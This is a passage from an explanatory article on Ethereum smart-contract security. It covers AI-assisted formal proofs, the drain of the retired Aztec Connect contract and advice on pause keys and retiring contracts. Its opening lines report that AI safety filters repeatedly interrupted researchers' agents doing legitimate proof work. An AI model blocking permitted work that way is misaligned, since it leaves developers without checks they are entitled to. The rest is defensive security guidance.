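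The AI companies' safety filters are an unexpected obstacle. Filters meant to stop hackers repeatedly interrupted Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's agents, and the proof for one Morpho contract took three sessions because of them. A developer who needs an urgent check could run into the same problem.

### When nobody can change the contract

An immutable contract is the best candidate for a proof, because one proof lasts for the contract's whole life. Developers have to complete the proof before deployment, though, because if a later audit finds a flaw, they can only try to get the money out.

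The developers of Aztec Connect, a service for private transactions on Ethereum, retired it in March 2023 and gave up their administrator keys. According to the security firm Halborn, this meant nobody could fix the contract. Some money stayed in it, and in June 2026 a thief used a flaw in the code to take about $2.2 million.

Giving up the keys was reasonable because nobody could then steal them or use them to take users' deposits. But the developers made that choice before AI agents could search old contracts for a dollar or two per contract.

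Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec* says that the company's monitoring service detected the thief's preparations six minutes before the theft. Blockaid sells this service, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. Six minutes is about 30 blocks, which would be plenty of time for an automatic system to pause a contract, but no one still had the power to pause Aztec Connect.

A post on DEV Community sensibly advises teams retiring a contract to move the remaining money out before they give up the keys, set a clear deadline for users to withdraw, and decide deliberately whether to keep an emergency pause. Taking down the website isn't enough, because anyone can still call the contract directly.

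If the keys are already gone, the team can ask users to withdraw, as the Ethereum Foundation did with Tornado Cash, and ask the operators of wallets and other contracts to stop sending money to the contract. Thieves can also learn of the flaw from a public warning, so it helps to contact the largest depositors privately first. Some teams may find someone willing to use the flaw to rescue the money, as an anonymous stranger did for the rewards contract in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. A rescue carries legal risk, and a thief who sees the transaction waiting in the pool may copy it.

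For new contracts, a team can keep a pause key that stops deposits and trades but cannot move money or block withdrawals. A thief who stole the key could interrupt the service but could not take the deposits. The key would not stop a theft through the withdrawal function, so that function is a good first candidate for a formal proof.
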